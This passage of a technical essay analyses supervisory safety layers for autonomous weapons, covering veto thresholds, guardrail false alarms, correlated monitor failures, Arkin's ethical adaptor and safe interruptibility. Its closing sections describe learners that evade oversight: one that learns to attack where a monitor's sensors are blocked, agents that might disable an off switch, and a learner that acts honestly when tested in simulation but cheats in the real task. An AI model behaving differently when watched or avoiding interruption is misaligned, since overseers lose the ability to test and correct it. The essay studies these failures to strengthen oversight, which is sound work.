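When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it stated that it understood this duty to bind only people with the authority and the practical ability to stop the attack. That seems sensible, but an armed force could then shrink the duty by buying weapons that can't be stopped. Article 57 limits this by also requiring attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. A commander with one bomb that can be diverted and one that can't may therefore have to use the first, if it would work.

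The words "becomes apparent" are hard to apply to an autonomous weapon. Suppose its software estimates a 60% chance that a child has entered the target area, but no person has seen the video. The treaty's drafters were thinking of human attackers, so the text doesn't settle whether the danger has become apparent.

The law doesn't always require an attacker to stop when one civilian arrives, because the expected harm might still be proportionate. In the bomb example, the layer would have 7 seconds to assess proportionality. A simpler rule, in keeping with Galliott and Scholz's short list, would divert the weapon whenever an unexpected civilian appeared. This rule would be stricter than the law and cause more false vetoes.

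#### How armed forces stop a weapon in flight

| Weapon | What can stop it after release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | The crew moves the laser spot to empty ground and the bomb follows it | Cloud or smoke can hide the spot |
| Loitering munition with an operator, such as the Switchblade | The operator waves it off, and it can circle and attack later | It needs a working radio link |
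| Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles | Controllers send a new target by satellite | It needs a working satellite link |
| Storm Shadow cruise missile | If it can't identify its target, it can fly to a crash point chosen beforehand | Nobody can send it new orders after launch |
| Basic GPS-guided bomb | Nothing, as it steers to coordinates loaded before release | It has no link for new coordinates |
| Unguided bomb, shell or bullet | Nothing | The point of no return is the moment of release |

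Of these, a loitering munition is the easiest to reconcile with the treaty, because it can suspend an attack as well as cancel it. The Storm Shadow's crash point is the closest to an on-board supervisory layer, because the missile checks its target and can divert to the crash point without human input. However, it checks whether it has found the right target, not whether civilians are nearby.

Militaries have used these methods to protect civilians. During its 2008–09 operation in Gaza, Israel released footage of missiles that crews had steered into open ground after people appeared near the target. Such videos show that crews can divert a weapon in time, but not how often they do, because armed forces choose which videos to publish.

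A NATO attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica, Serbia, in April 1999, which killed at least ten people, shows how little time a crew may have to stop a weapon after release. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the first of two guided weapons was on its way. NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, said that the crew member steering it saw the train less than a second before impact. A committee that reviewed the case for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal considered a longer estimate and concluded that the crew member would still probably have had less than 7 or 8 seconds.

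The crew then launched a second weapon at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. The committee found no basis for investigating the first strike. It was divided over whether the second had been reckless, but recommended against investigating that one too. A supervisory layer might have had too little time to divert the first weapon. Before the second launch, it would have had fresh evidence that a passenger train was on the bridge, and a simple veto could have stopped the attack.

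#### If the link fails

An enemy can jam a radio link, and hills or buildings can block it. The designer has to decide in advance what the weapon does if the link is lost. If it continues, nobody can withdraw the last approval. If it diverts, an enemy with a jammer could defeat every attack.

A designer who prefers to divert could use a "heartbeat", a regular signal whose absence reveals a fault. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* lists this as a way to detect failed components. The control station could send the heartbeat, and the weapon would turn away if several in a row failed to arrive. Waiting for several avoids a diversion after every brief interruption, but it adds to the latency. If the station sends one signal a second and the weapon waits for three to go missing, the wait uses 3 of the 7 seconds in the bomb example. An on-board check works without the link, but it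 can't receive information that only the commander has, such as news of a ceasefire.

#### Where the diverted weapon lands

A bomb diverted after release still has to land somewhere. Switching off the laser that guides a bomb doesn't reliably abort the strike, because the bomb continues unguided and may land close to the original target. Some weapons can disarm or destroy themselves in the air, but the falling weapon or its debris can still kill people.

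The size of the explosion also affects the point of no return. If a bomb accelerates sideways at a for t seconds, it moves its point of impact by about

d = ½at².

At an illustrative sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, or about 2 g, the bomb can shift its point of impact by 250 metres in 5 seconds but only 40 metres in 2. It would need nearly 8 seconds to clear the hypothetical 2,000-foot (610-metre) casualty radius of the GBU-12 in Arkin's simulation. Even if it could still steer 5 seconds before impact, it couldn't move far enough to protect a civilian standing at the target.

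The layer therefore has to choose a diversion point before release, check it against the same prohibitions as the target, and keep checking it while the bomb falls, because someone may walk into the area. If the layer can't find a suitable point within the bomb's reach, it should judge the attack as if the bomb couldn't be diverted.

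## Setting the threshold between false vetoes and missed violations

A supervisory layer can rarely determine with certainty whether an attack is permissible, so somebody has to decide how probable a violation must be before the layer steps in. The robot would never fire if the layer blocked every attack that might break a rule, but the layer would stop almost nothing if it required proof of a violation.

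### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a proposed attack is impermissible, C<sub>f</sub> the cost of a false veto and C<sub>m</sub> the cost of a missed violation. A veto is a mistake only if the attack was permissible, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C<sub>f</sub>. Letting the attack through has an expected cost of pC<sub>m</sub>. The layer should therefore veto when pC<sub>m</sub> is greater than (1 − p)C<sub>f</sub>, which rearranges to

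p > C<sub>f</sub> / (C<sub>f</sub> + C<sub>m</sub>).

If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false veto, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version of this rule for any decision between two options. The costs don't have to be money. It can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a layer with a 1% threshold will veto many attacks that are probably lawful.

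Each cost is a difference between two outcomes. C<sub>f</sub> is how much worse the outcome is if the layer vetoes a permissible attack than if it lets it through. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. In a hypothetical case where a false veto leads to the deaths of three soldiers, a designer might count the same soldiers twice, as three lives lost after the veto and three lives saved after a correct pass. With C<sub>m</sub> at 27 lives, this double counting would raise the threshold from 10% to about 18%.

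The threshold can also change from one attack to the next, because the consequences of a wrong decision vary. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes setting a separate threshold for each case. A bomb aimed near a full school could kill far more people than a rifle shot, so the layer should veto the bomb at a lower probability of violation.

The formula works only if p is a calibrated probability. As *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, a score that only ranks cases from safer to riskier isn't enough. A 1% threshold is especially demanding because the software has to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from a risk of 2%. If the score ranks cases well but isn't calibrated, engineers can try different cut-offs on cases they kept out of training and choose the one with the lowest total loss, but they still need to know how bad each kind of error is.

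### Who sets the costs

Any threshold τ implies a view about the costs, whether or not anybody has stated one. Reversing the formula gives

C<sub>m</sub> / C<sub>f</sub> = (1 − τ) / τ.

An engineer who leaves a classifier's threshold at the usual 50% treats killing a civilian as no worse than sparing a lawful target. If Arkin's governor requires a certainty of 0.9 about a target's class, the robot may fire when the chance of error is as high as 10%, which implies that firing on a wrongly identified target is nine times as bad as sparing a lawful one. An armed force could at least write this ratio down so that its lawyers and commanders can argue about it before the mission.

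False vetoes can also lead to deaths, so a high ratio isn't always the humane choice. Suppose a missed violation kills four civilians on average. If the layer wrongly spares a mortar crew that goes on to kill one person, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the crew is shelling a crowded shelter and would kill 12 people, the threshold rises to 12/(12 + 4), or 75%, and the layer would allow some attacks on people who are more likely than not to be civilians.

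The arithmetic is correct, but acting on the result would be unlawful. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The treaty doesn't quantify doubt, and the United Kingdom stated on ratification that it understood the rule to cover only substantial doubt. Even on that reading, a 75% chance that the target is a civilian is far too high to permit an attack. A designer could weigh the harms of false vetoes and missed violations to make the layer stricter than the law requires, but never more permissive.

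The harm from a false veto is also easy to exaggerate, because the robot can often look again and attack later, while it can't undo a missed violation. If the robot could still stop the mortar crew in time after four out of five false vetoes, the expected loss from a false veto would fall from 1 life to 0.2, and the threshold from 20% to about 5%. Whoever estimates these losses should therefore consider what the robot, or anyone else nearby, could still do after a veto.

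### A governor for robot arms

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, describe a supervisory layer that uses a threshold of this kind. A small language model reads a written description of a robot arm's task and outputs the probability p that the task is unethical. The layer then calculates a risk score:

R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V.

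U is the model's uncertainty, 1 − max(p, 1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. V is the variance of the two probabilities p and 1 − p. The arm carries out the task if R is below a threshold and otherwise moves to a safe pose.

The score seems to combine three kinds of evidence, but with only two classes, U and V both depend entirely on p. The reported scores reach about 0.67, which fits the sample variance, V = 2(p − ½)². (The other common definition is half as large, and with it no score could exceed 0.65.) Substituting for U and V gives

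- R = 0.4p² + 0.4p + 0.1 when p is at most ½;
- R = 0.4p² + 0.3 when p is at least ½.

Both expressions rise with p, and they meet at R = 0.4. Ranking tasks by R therefore gives the same order as ranking them by p, despite the uncertainty terms. The smaller variance also gives this order. Vetoing at R = 0.4 is the same as vetoing at p = 50%.

The extra terms do make the threshold easier to set wrongly. R is 0.1 even when p is zero, so a designer who mistook R for a probability and set the threshold at 0.01 would veto everything. A 1% probability corresponds to a threshold of about 0.104. Uncertainty could change the ordering only if the layer had information that p doesn't already contain, such as disagreement between separately trained models.

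#### How often it was right

The developers trained the language model on ETHICS, a dataset of written descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions, and tested it on descriptions they had held back.

| Description | Model judged it acceptable | Model judged it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

If each "unacceptable" verdict led to a veto, the false-veto rate would be 21.6% (324 of 1,497) and the miss rate would be 32.6% (419 of 1,285). These figures measure only agreement with written moral judgements. To judge a robot's actions, the layer would also need to know what was in front of the arm.

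The model's probabilities look worse than its verdicts. Its loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose during training from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the held-back descriptions. A model that answered 50% every time would have had a loss of 0.69. The developers acknowledge that the model overfitted, or memorised its training examples, but also call its behaviour consistent with a conservative safety filter. That description is hard to accept, because the model missed a larger share of violations than the share of acceptable actions it blocked, and a conservative filter should do the opposite.

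### When violations are rare

About 46% of the test descriptions were unacceptable. A well-designed controller should propose unlawful attacks much less often. Suppose it proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 2% are unlawful, and that a supervisory layer has the same error rates when judging attacks as the robot-arm governor had in its test.

| | Proposals | Vetoed | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 980 | about 212 | about 768 |
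| Unlawful | 20 | 13 or 14 | 6 or 7 |

Only about 6% of the vetoes are correct. The layer catches two-thirds of the unlawful attacks, but lawful attacks are so much more common that even a moderate false-veto rate produces far more false vetoes than correct ones. To make half the vetoes correct without catching fewer violations, the designers would have to cut the false-veto rate from 21.6% to about 1.4%.

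A layer with this record could still be worth having, depending on how harmful missed violations are relative to false vetoes. The next table compares the layer with two cruder policies, with the harm of each false veto set to 1.

| Cost of a missed violation | No layer | With the layer | Veto every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 277 | 980 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 538 | 980 |
| 99 | 1,980 | 858 | 980 |
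| 200 | 4,000 | 1,516 | 980 |

The layer is the best of the three policies only if a missed violation is between about 16 and 118 times as bad as a false veto. If the ratio is lower, the false vetoes do more harm than the violations the layer prevents would have done, and if it is higher, the robot shouldn't fire at all.

Rare violations also change what the model's probabilities mean. Elkan proves how to correct them when the share of positive cases changes but the cases of each kind stay the same. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the correction is

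new odds = old odds × (odds of a violation in use) / (odds of a violation in training).

If violations made up 46% of the training data and make up 2% of real proposals, a model output of 50% corresponds to a real probability of only about 2.3%. To veto proposals whose real probability of being a violation is above 1%, the layer should set its threshold at a model output of about 30%. Both figures are correct only if the model's outputs were calibrated to begin with, which they don't appear to have been here.

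#### What the record does to trust

An operator who reviewed these vetoes would find about 16 false ones for every correct one. People who work with an alarm that is usually false tend to stop taking it seriously, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. The F-16 pilot who expected colleagues to switch off Auto GCAS after one unnecessary pull-up had the same worry.

Suppose operators could reverse vetoes and, out of habit, reversed nine in ten without looking closely. They would undo about 12 of the 13 or 14 correct vetoes, and nearly 19 of the 20 unlawful attacks would go ahead. The layer's measured miss rate would stay the same.

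Operators could also trust the layer's approvals too much. More than 99% of the attacks it lets through are lawful, but 98% of all proposals were lawful before it checked them. If a commander took each approval as confirmation that the attack was lawful and gave up an independent check that used to catch a few violations, adding the layer could make the robot more dangerous.

### False alarms on harmless tasks

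Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six supervisory layers for simulated household robots run by language models. To measure false alarms, they gave the robots 300 harmless tasks and varied the point at which each layer stepped in. These are the results with text input and the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the robot's planner.

| Layer | What it checks | How it decides | Harmless tasks blocked |
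|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | The instruction | Trained classifier | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard | The finished plan | Trained classifier | 18.4% |
| EMBGuard | The instruction | Trained classifier | 18.1% |
| EMBGuard | The finished plan | Trained classifier | 26.8% |
| MADRA | The instruction | Debate between language models | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | The finished plan | Rules that a language model adapts to the scene | 3.3% |
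| AgentSpec | Each action | Fixed rules | 3.7% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | Rules that a language model generates | 74.9% |

Both classifiers raised more false alarms when checking the plan than when checking the instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that a detailed plan contains verbs that look risky out of context. This would be a serious problem on a weapon, because every plan to attack, lawful or not, contains such verbs. But the stage of the check affects false alarms less than the rules do. AgentSpec and RoboSafe both check each action just before the robot carries it out, yet RoboSafe blocked about 20 times as many harmless tasks.

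False alarms also reduced the amount of work the robots finished. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the planner, a robot completed 64.8% of the harmless tasks without any safety layer, 63.8% with AgentSpec, 53.0% with Llama Guard checking its plans and 11.3% with RoboSafe, which blocked 91% of the tasks. The robot failed more than a third of the tasks even when nothing blocked it, so false alarms don't account for all the unfinished tasks.

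The same tests measured how much each layer slowed the robot. With GPT-4o, the classifiers and AgentSpec left the total time almost unchanged, at 0.96 to 1.15 times that of the unguarded robot. The robot took about 2.7 times as long with MADRA or RoboGuard, and 4.5 times as long with RoboSafe. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the ratio rose to 15 for RoboGuard and 20 for RoboSafe. These ratios understate how much layers that block a lot slow the robot, since a blocked task ends early.

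The time a layer spends on its own checks is a better guide for a weapon. With GPT-4o as the planner, the checks took too little time to register for AgentSpec and under 1 second per task for the classifiers, but 7.6 seconds for RoboGuard and 22.8 for RoboSafe. A robot might be able to wait that long before release, but either delay would be too long in the earlier example of a bomb with 7 seconds left to divert.

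RoboSafe was also the best of the six at stopping harmful tasks, so its false alarms came with some added protection. When the classifiers received a camera image as well as text, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful tasks. EMBGuard's false alarm rate on plans, for example, fell from 26.8% to 18.1%. Wang and colleagues think that ordinary household scenery made the signs of danger harder to detect.

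Both results resemble a change of threshold, like adjusting the sensitivity setting in Qin and colleagues' simulated monitor, more than an improvement in judgement. Only a layer that separates permissible from impermissible actions more accurately can reduce both false vetoes and missed violations. Even then, most vetoes may be wrong if violations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 proposals were violations, a layer that caught them all and matched Llama Guard's lowest false-veto rate in the table, 2.7%, would also veto about 26 permissible proposals.

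### Adding a second layer

If one layer misses too much, a designer could add another and block the attack if either layer vetoes it. Let m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> be their miss rates. The chance that both miss a violation is

m<sub>1</sub> × (the chance that layer 2 misses, given that layer 1 has missed).

If the errors are independent, the probability that both layers miss a violation is m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>. Two layers that each miss 10% of violations would together miss 1%. False vetoes would increase, though, because either layer can cause one. If each wrongly vetoes 5% of permissible attacks, the pair would veto 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. Requiring both layers to agree on a veto would instead reduce false vetoes and increase misses.

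Layers that share a sensor break the assumption of independence. Suppose two layers use the same camera. In clear weather, each misses 2% of violations, and in fog, each misses 80%. Fog is present for 10% of attacks. Each layer's overall miss rate is 9.8%, and multiplying the two gives just under 1%. But both layers face the fog at the same time. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, the real joint rate is

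0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 6.4%,

nearly seven times the estimate. If both layers also take their identification of the target from the same perception software, a single wrong label can defeat both of them in clear weather too.

Using different kinds of sensors can often reduce shared weaknesses but can't remove them entirely, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models a self-driving car with two different sensors. Heavy traffic directly makes one sensor less reliable and hides objects from the other, so a standard analysis that treats the causes as independent misses the connection. The data are illustrative, but the mechanism is realistic. For example, fog scatters light on its way to both a camera and a laser scanner, while radar copes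 much better with bad weather, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026).

Separately written programs can share weaknesses even when their inputs are sound. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently. *Probably not*, a University of Washington teaching note, summarises the result. Independent versions of the same specification often contain similar errors, so extra versions may add some reliability but don't multiply it. If two teams both misunderstand a rule about hospitals, the layers they build will miss the same attack.

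Language models also tend to be wrong in the same cases. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents that sorted cases by urgency were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. When the first agent was wrong, the second was also wrong about 69% of the time. Comparing their answers didn't reveal 57.2% of the system's errors, because the two agents agreed in those cases.

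Two layers are more likely to miss the same violations if they use copies of one model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies were all wrong at once 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, depending on the model. Different models are better, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their mistakes also overlap, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A designer who replaces both layers with better models may therefore reduce each layer's miss rate but benefit less from having a second layer.

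The controller and the supervisory layer can share weaknesses too. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli warn in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022) that training a controller may make its monitor less effective. Suppose a controller proposes 20 unlawful attacks, and the layer catches the 14 obvious ones but misses 6 subtle ones. Further training teaches the controller to avoid the obvious ones. An engineer who applied the old 30% miss rate to the remaining 6 would expect about 2 to get through, but all 6 would. The robot would be no more dangerous than before, because the same 6 attacks got through before the training, but the layer would no longer stop any.

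Engineers should therefore measure how often the layers fail together, using the robot's own controller and sensors, though showing that the rate is very low takes a great many tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. Without that assumption, a designer can promise only that two layers, either of which can veto, will miss no more violations than the better one would alone.

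## Correcting the robot after harm has been done

A strike can pass every check and still do more damage than the supervisory layer predicted. Arkin's ethical adaptor then switches off some or all of the robot's weapons for the rest of the mission. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presented a prototype.

The adaptor keeps a running total called "guilt", though Arkin and colleagues state that the robot doesn't feel anything. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where guilt is about a particular act and can change how a person behaves afterwards.

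After each strike, the adaptor works as follows.

1. The robot estimates the damage it actually did, using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It counts civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings.
2. The adaptor compares this with the governor's forecast. If d<sub>i</sub> is the observed damage of type i, f<sub>i</sub> the forecast and t<sub>i</sub> a tolerance, guilt increases when d<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub> > t<sub>i</sub>. With a tolerance of zero, a single unexpected casualty is enough.
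3. It calculates the increase and adds it to the total.
4. It switches off every class of weapon whose threshold the total has passed. The most destructive class has the lowest threshold, so the robot loses it first.
5. At the maximum, it switches off all the weapons. The robot can still do non-lethal work such as reconnaissance, but it can't fire again until people have reviewed what happened.

Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel also raises the total. Nothing lowers it during the mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

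### Two civilians and a damaged building

The increase after a strike is

guilt added = a(β − θ), where β = σ<sub>1</sub>β<sub>1</sub> + σ<sub>2</sub>β<sub>2</sub> + σ<sub>3</sub>β<sub>3</sub> + σ<sub>4</sub>β<sub>4</sub> + τ.

Each β<sub>k</sub> measures one kind of harm, and σ<sub>k</sub> is its weight. τ accounts for operators' criticism, and θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission. The scaling factor a is 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Arkin's team adapted the formula from a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which gives the probability that a person feels guilty in a given situation.

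| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

The team chose these values arbitrarily to show that the mechanism runs, and they don't recommend them for real missions.

In the published example, an unmanned helicopter patrols two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit in the first zone after forecasting no civilian casualties and no excessive structural damage. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two civilians, and the helicopter detects that a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. The adaptor treats each kind of damage as one level worse than forecast. The mission has medium necessity, and the calculation includes nothing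 for θ or τ, so the increase is

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

The maximum is 100. The new total is above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor switches them off, and the helicopter has to use its missiles in the second kill zone. That strike also causes more civilian casualties than forecast, which brings the total to the maximum, and the adaptor disables everything.

To get there, the second strike had to add at least 42.25. One level of excess casualties adds 37.5 and each death adds 0.75, so one level of excess and seven deaths would have been enough, even with no damage to buildings.

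The example doesn't quite follow the table's definitions. It uses damage beyond the forecast, while the table uses damage beyond what the target's military necessity allows. If the target's grade had allowed a low level of damage, a programmer who followed the table literally would have added only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and the helicopter would probably have kept its bombs. The example's version seems closer to the adaptor's purpose, which is to react to outcomes the robot didn't expect.

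### Problems with the score

A single friendly casualty disarms the robot. On a medium mission, each civilian death that the governor predicted and allowed adds at most 0.75 to the robot's guilt score, so at least 134 such deaths would be needed to pass the maximum. In the convoy scenario, the governor had predicted that its bomb might kill the people in the taxi, so the adaptor would have added almost nothing to the score if they had died.

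The total therefore mostly measures how wrong the robot's forecasts were. That makes it a reasonable fault detector, since a robot whose forecasts keep failing shouldn't be carrying its largest weapons. But it is a poor measure of wrongdoing, because a terrible decision that turns out exactly as forecast barely raises the total.

The infinite weight can also cause a programming error. In the published calculation, the term for friendly casualties is 0 × ∞, which has no defined value. Standard floating-point arithmetic returns "not a number", and any test of whether that is greater than 100 comes out false. A programmer who copied the formula directly could build an adaptor that never disarms the robot. Testing for friendly casualties separately would be safer.

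The scaling factor is harder to defend. The first strike would have added 77 on a low-necessity mission but only 38.5 on a high-necessity one, where the robot could make three such strikes, rather than two, before losing all its weapons. The governor already allows more collateral damage for important targets, so the scaling factor counts importance a second time. Disarming a robot is a greater loss when the mission matters more, but the reason to withdraw the bombs is that the forecasts were wrong, and the mission's importance doesn't make them more accurate.

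The adaptor counts only damage that is reported. In the example, the ground forces found the bodies, while the helicopter detected only the damage to the building. With no friendly forces nearby to report the bodies, the increase would have been 0.75 × 25 = 18.75. People trapped under rubble, or who die in hospital a week later, may never enter the calculation. The worst case is misidentification. If the perception software labelled a farmer as a soldier before the strike, it may well count him as a dead soldier afterwards, and the adaptor will record a success.

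In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objects that the adaptor starts only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. He also doubts that a robot could learn much from that, because few battlefield situations are identical. The first objection is correct, so the adaptor can't replace a veto. The second applies to a robot that tries to learn which situations to avoid, but the adaptor doesn't need to recognise a similar situation to switch off the bombs. LaGrandeur also criticises Arkin for reducing guilt to "True or False", but the published adaptor uses a graded total.

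Arkin and colleagues answer doubts about the numbers by arguing that the system can only become less destructive when outcomes are uncertain or inaccurate. They think a robot that can lay down its arms after something unexpected is better than one that can't. A badly chosen weight might disarm the robot too late or too early, but it can't restore a weapon.

This is a good argument for having an adaptor, but the adaptor has limits. Disarming too early can leave friendly troops without support, and an enemy who knew about the mechanism could try to trigger it with false reports of civilian deaths. Restricting a robot to smaller weapons also doesn't correct the cause of the error. If the helicopter bombed the wrong house because of a bad coordinate, it might fire a missile at the wrong house next. Each robot also has its own total, so another helicopter with the same faulty map would still have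 its bombs. A designer could have every robot that shares the data lose the same weapons until somebody finds the fault.

### What the review needs to know

The design includes an after-action step that would examine why guilt built up and could add new prohibitions to the governor. In 2012, Arkin and colleagues wrote that this step "remains to be implemented". The prototype can therefore disarm a robot, but for now people have to work out what went wrong.

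Investigators need records of what led to the harm. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store its sensor readings and internal status. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, so that an investigator can find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. For Arkin's governor, that would mean storing the assertions on the blackboard, the constraints in force, the damage forecast and the position from which the robot released the weapon.

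*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Each record has the date and time from the recorder's clock and the time from the robot's, in case the two disagree. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

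A weapon would need a stricter version of the draft standard. The draft makes every sensor reading optional, as well as the field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, so a compliant log could omit the veto altogether. That flexibility suits a standard for many kinds of social robot, but an investigator of a lethal strike would need those fields. The draft also protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental corruption, but somebody who altered a record could calculate a new checksum.

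On long missions, a robot's recorder can overwrite the data from a strike. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds. If a drone strikes two hours into a 24-hour patrol, a 17-hour recorder will have overwritten the data from the strike by the time the drone lands. The recorder should protect the data around each strike and each veto from being overwritten.

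A log doesn't record everything investigators need to know. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers interviewed the victim and witnesses and compared their accounts with the black-box data to establish what happened, why, and how to stop it from happening again. After an air strike, the witnesses may be dead or in enemy territory, so investigators would depend more heavily on the log.

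#### From a finding to a constraint

Not every finding calls for a new rule. These are some invented explanations for the helicopter's first strike.

| What the review finds | What should change |
|---|---|
| The damaged building wasn't on the map | The map, on every robot that uses it |
| The governor's figures understated the bomb's blast radius | The weapon data |
| The bomb landed away from its aiming point | The guidance system, or the forecast's allowance for error |
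| The software identified the two civilians as soldiers | The perception software or its certainty threshold |
| The forecast was sound, but no rule covered this kind of place | The list of prohibitions |

Only the last needs a new constraint, which belongs in the governor's long-term memory if it should apply on every mission. A new prohibition can't release a weapon, but it can cause false vetoes, especially if investigators draft it broadly after a shocking event. They could check for false vetoes by running the new rule on stored evidence from past strikes that lawyers considered lawful. This requires keeping records of uneventful missions too.

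LaGrandeur asks how many atrocities a robot would have to commit before it had enough examples to avoid them all. The answer depends on how general the new rules are. A rule against bombing one street corner prevents very little, while "no bombs within 600 metres of an occupied market" could prevent attacks in towns the robot has never seen.

### When a controller learns from its vetoes

If a controller keeps learning while it works, vetoes can change its behaviour without anybody writing a new rule. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate this danger with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It should prefer to carry, but half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside now earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay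 in and sort boxes, though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

An algorithm could also learn to prevent the interruption, for example by disabling the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions don't stop it from learning to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Such a learner doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether a learner has this property depends on one term in its learning rule. Both rules below estimate an action's value from its immediate reward r plus the value of what comes next, discounted by γ.

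- Q-learning uses r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′), the value of the *best* action available in the next state s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γQ(s′, a<sub>next</sub>), the value of the action the robot *actually takes* next, even if the supervisory layer imposed it.

Suppose an armed robot can fly to position A, where it would propose a strike worth 10 points, or to position B, where the strike is worth 5. The layer always vetoes the strike at A and never the one at B. Holding fire is worth 0, and γ is 0.9 (the numbers are invented). Once Q-learning has learned what the strikes are worth, it assigns a value of 9 to flying to A and 4.5 to flying to B, so the robot keeps going to A and the layer keeps vetoing. Sarsa assigns 0 to flying to A, so the robot goes to B.

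Sarsa's choice is better if B is a lawful place to attack from. But the layer might fail to veto at B because smoke there hides a cemetery from its sensors. The robot would then have learned through Sarsa to attack from a place where the layer's sensors are blocked. The learning rule doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which it updates its estimates using an action sampled from its own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

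The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, so some interruptions must fail, although the failure rate can shrink towards zero. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of ignoring an interruption at step t is c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with live weapons. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes instead moving the interrupted learner into a simulated world where it keeps collecting rewards. This removes the incentive to resist, but on a weapon it would also reward the controller for a simulated version of the strike the layer had just forbidden.

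#### What later work found

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed the difference to whether a learning algorithm is off-policy or on-policy. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn about one way of behaving while following another, and on-policy ones such as Sarsa learn about the behaviour they are following. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the result depends on the quantity the algorithm optimises, not on this division. One version of Sarsa, which they call virtual Sarsa, is on-policy but ignores interventions just as Q-learning does.

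They demonstrated this with a supervisor that tests a learner before letting it act. The learner chooses between a simulated task, which earns 0 points, and a real one, which earns 2. A flaw in the rewards lets it earn 1 extra point on either task by cheating. If the learner chooses the real task, the supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner loses 3 points.

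| Algorithm | Task it chooses | When simulated | In the real task | Reward for its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Ordinary ("empirical") Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

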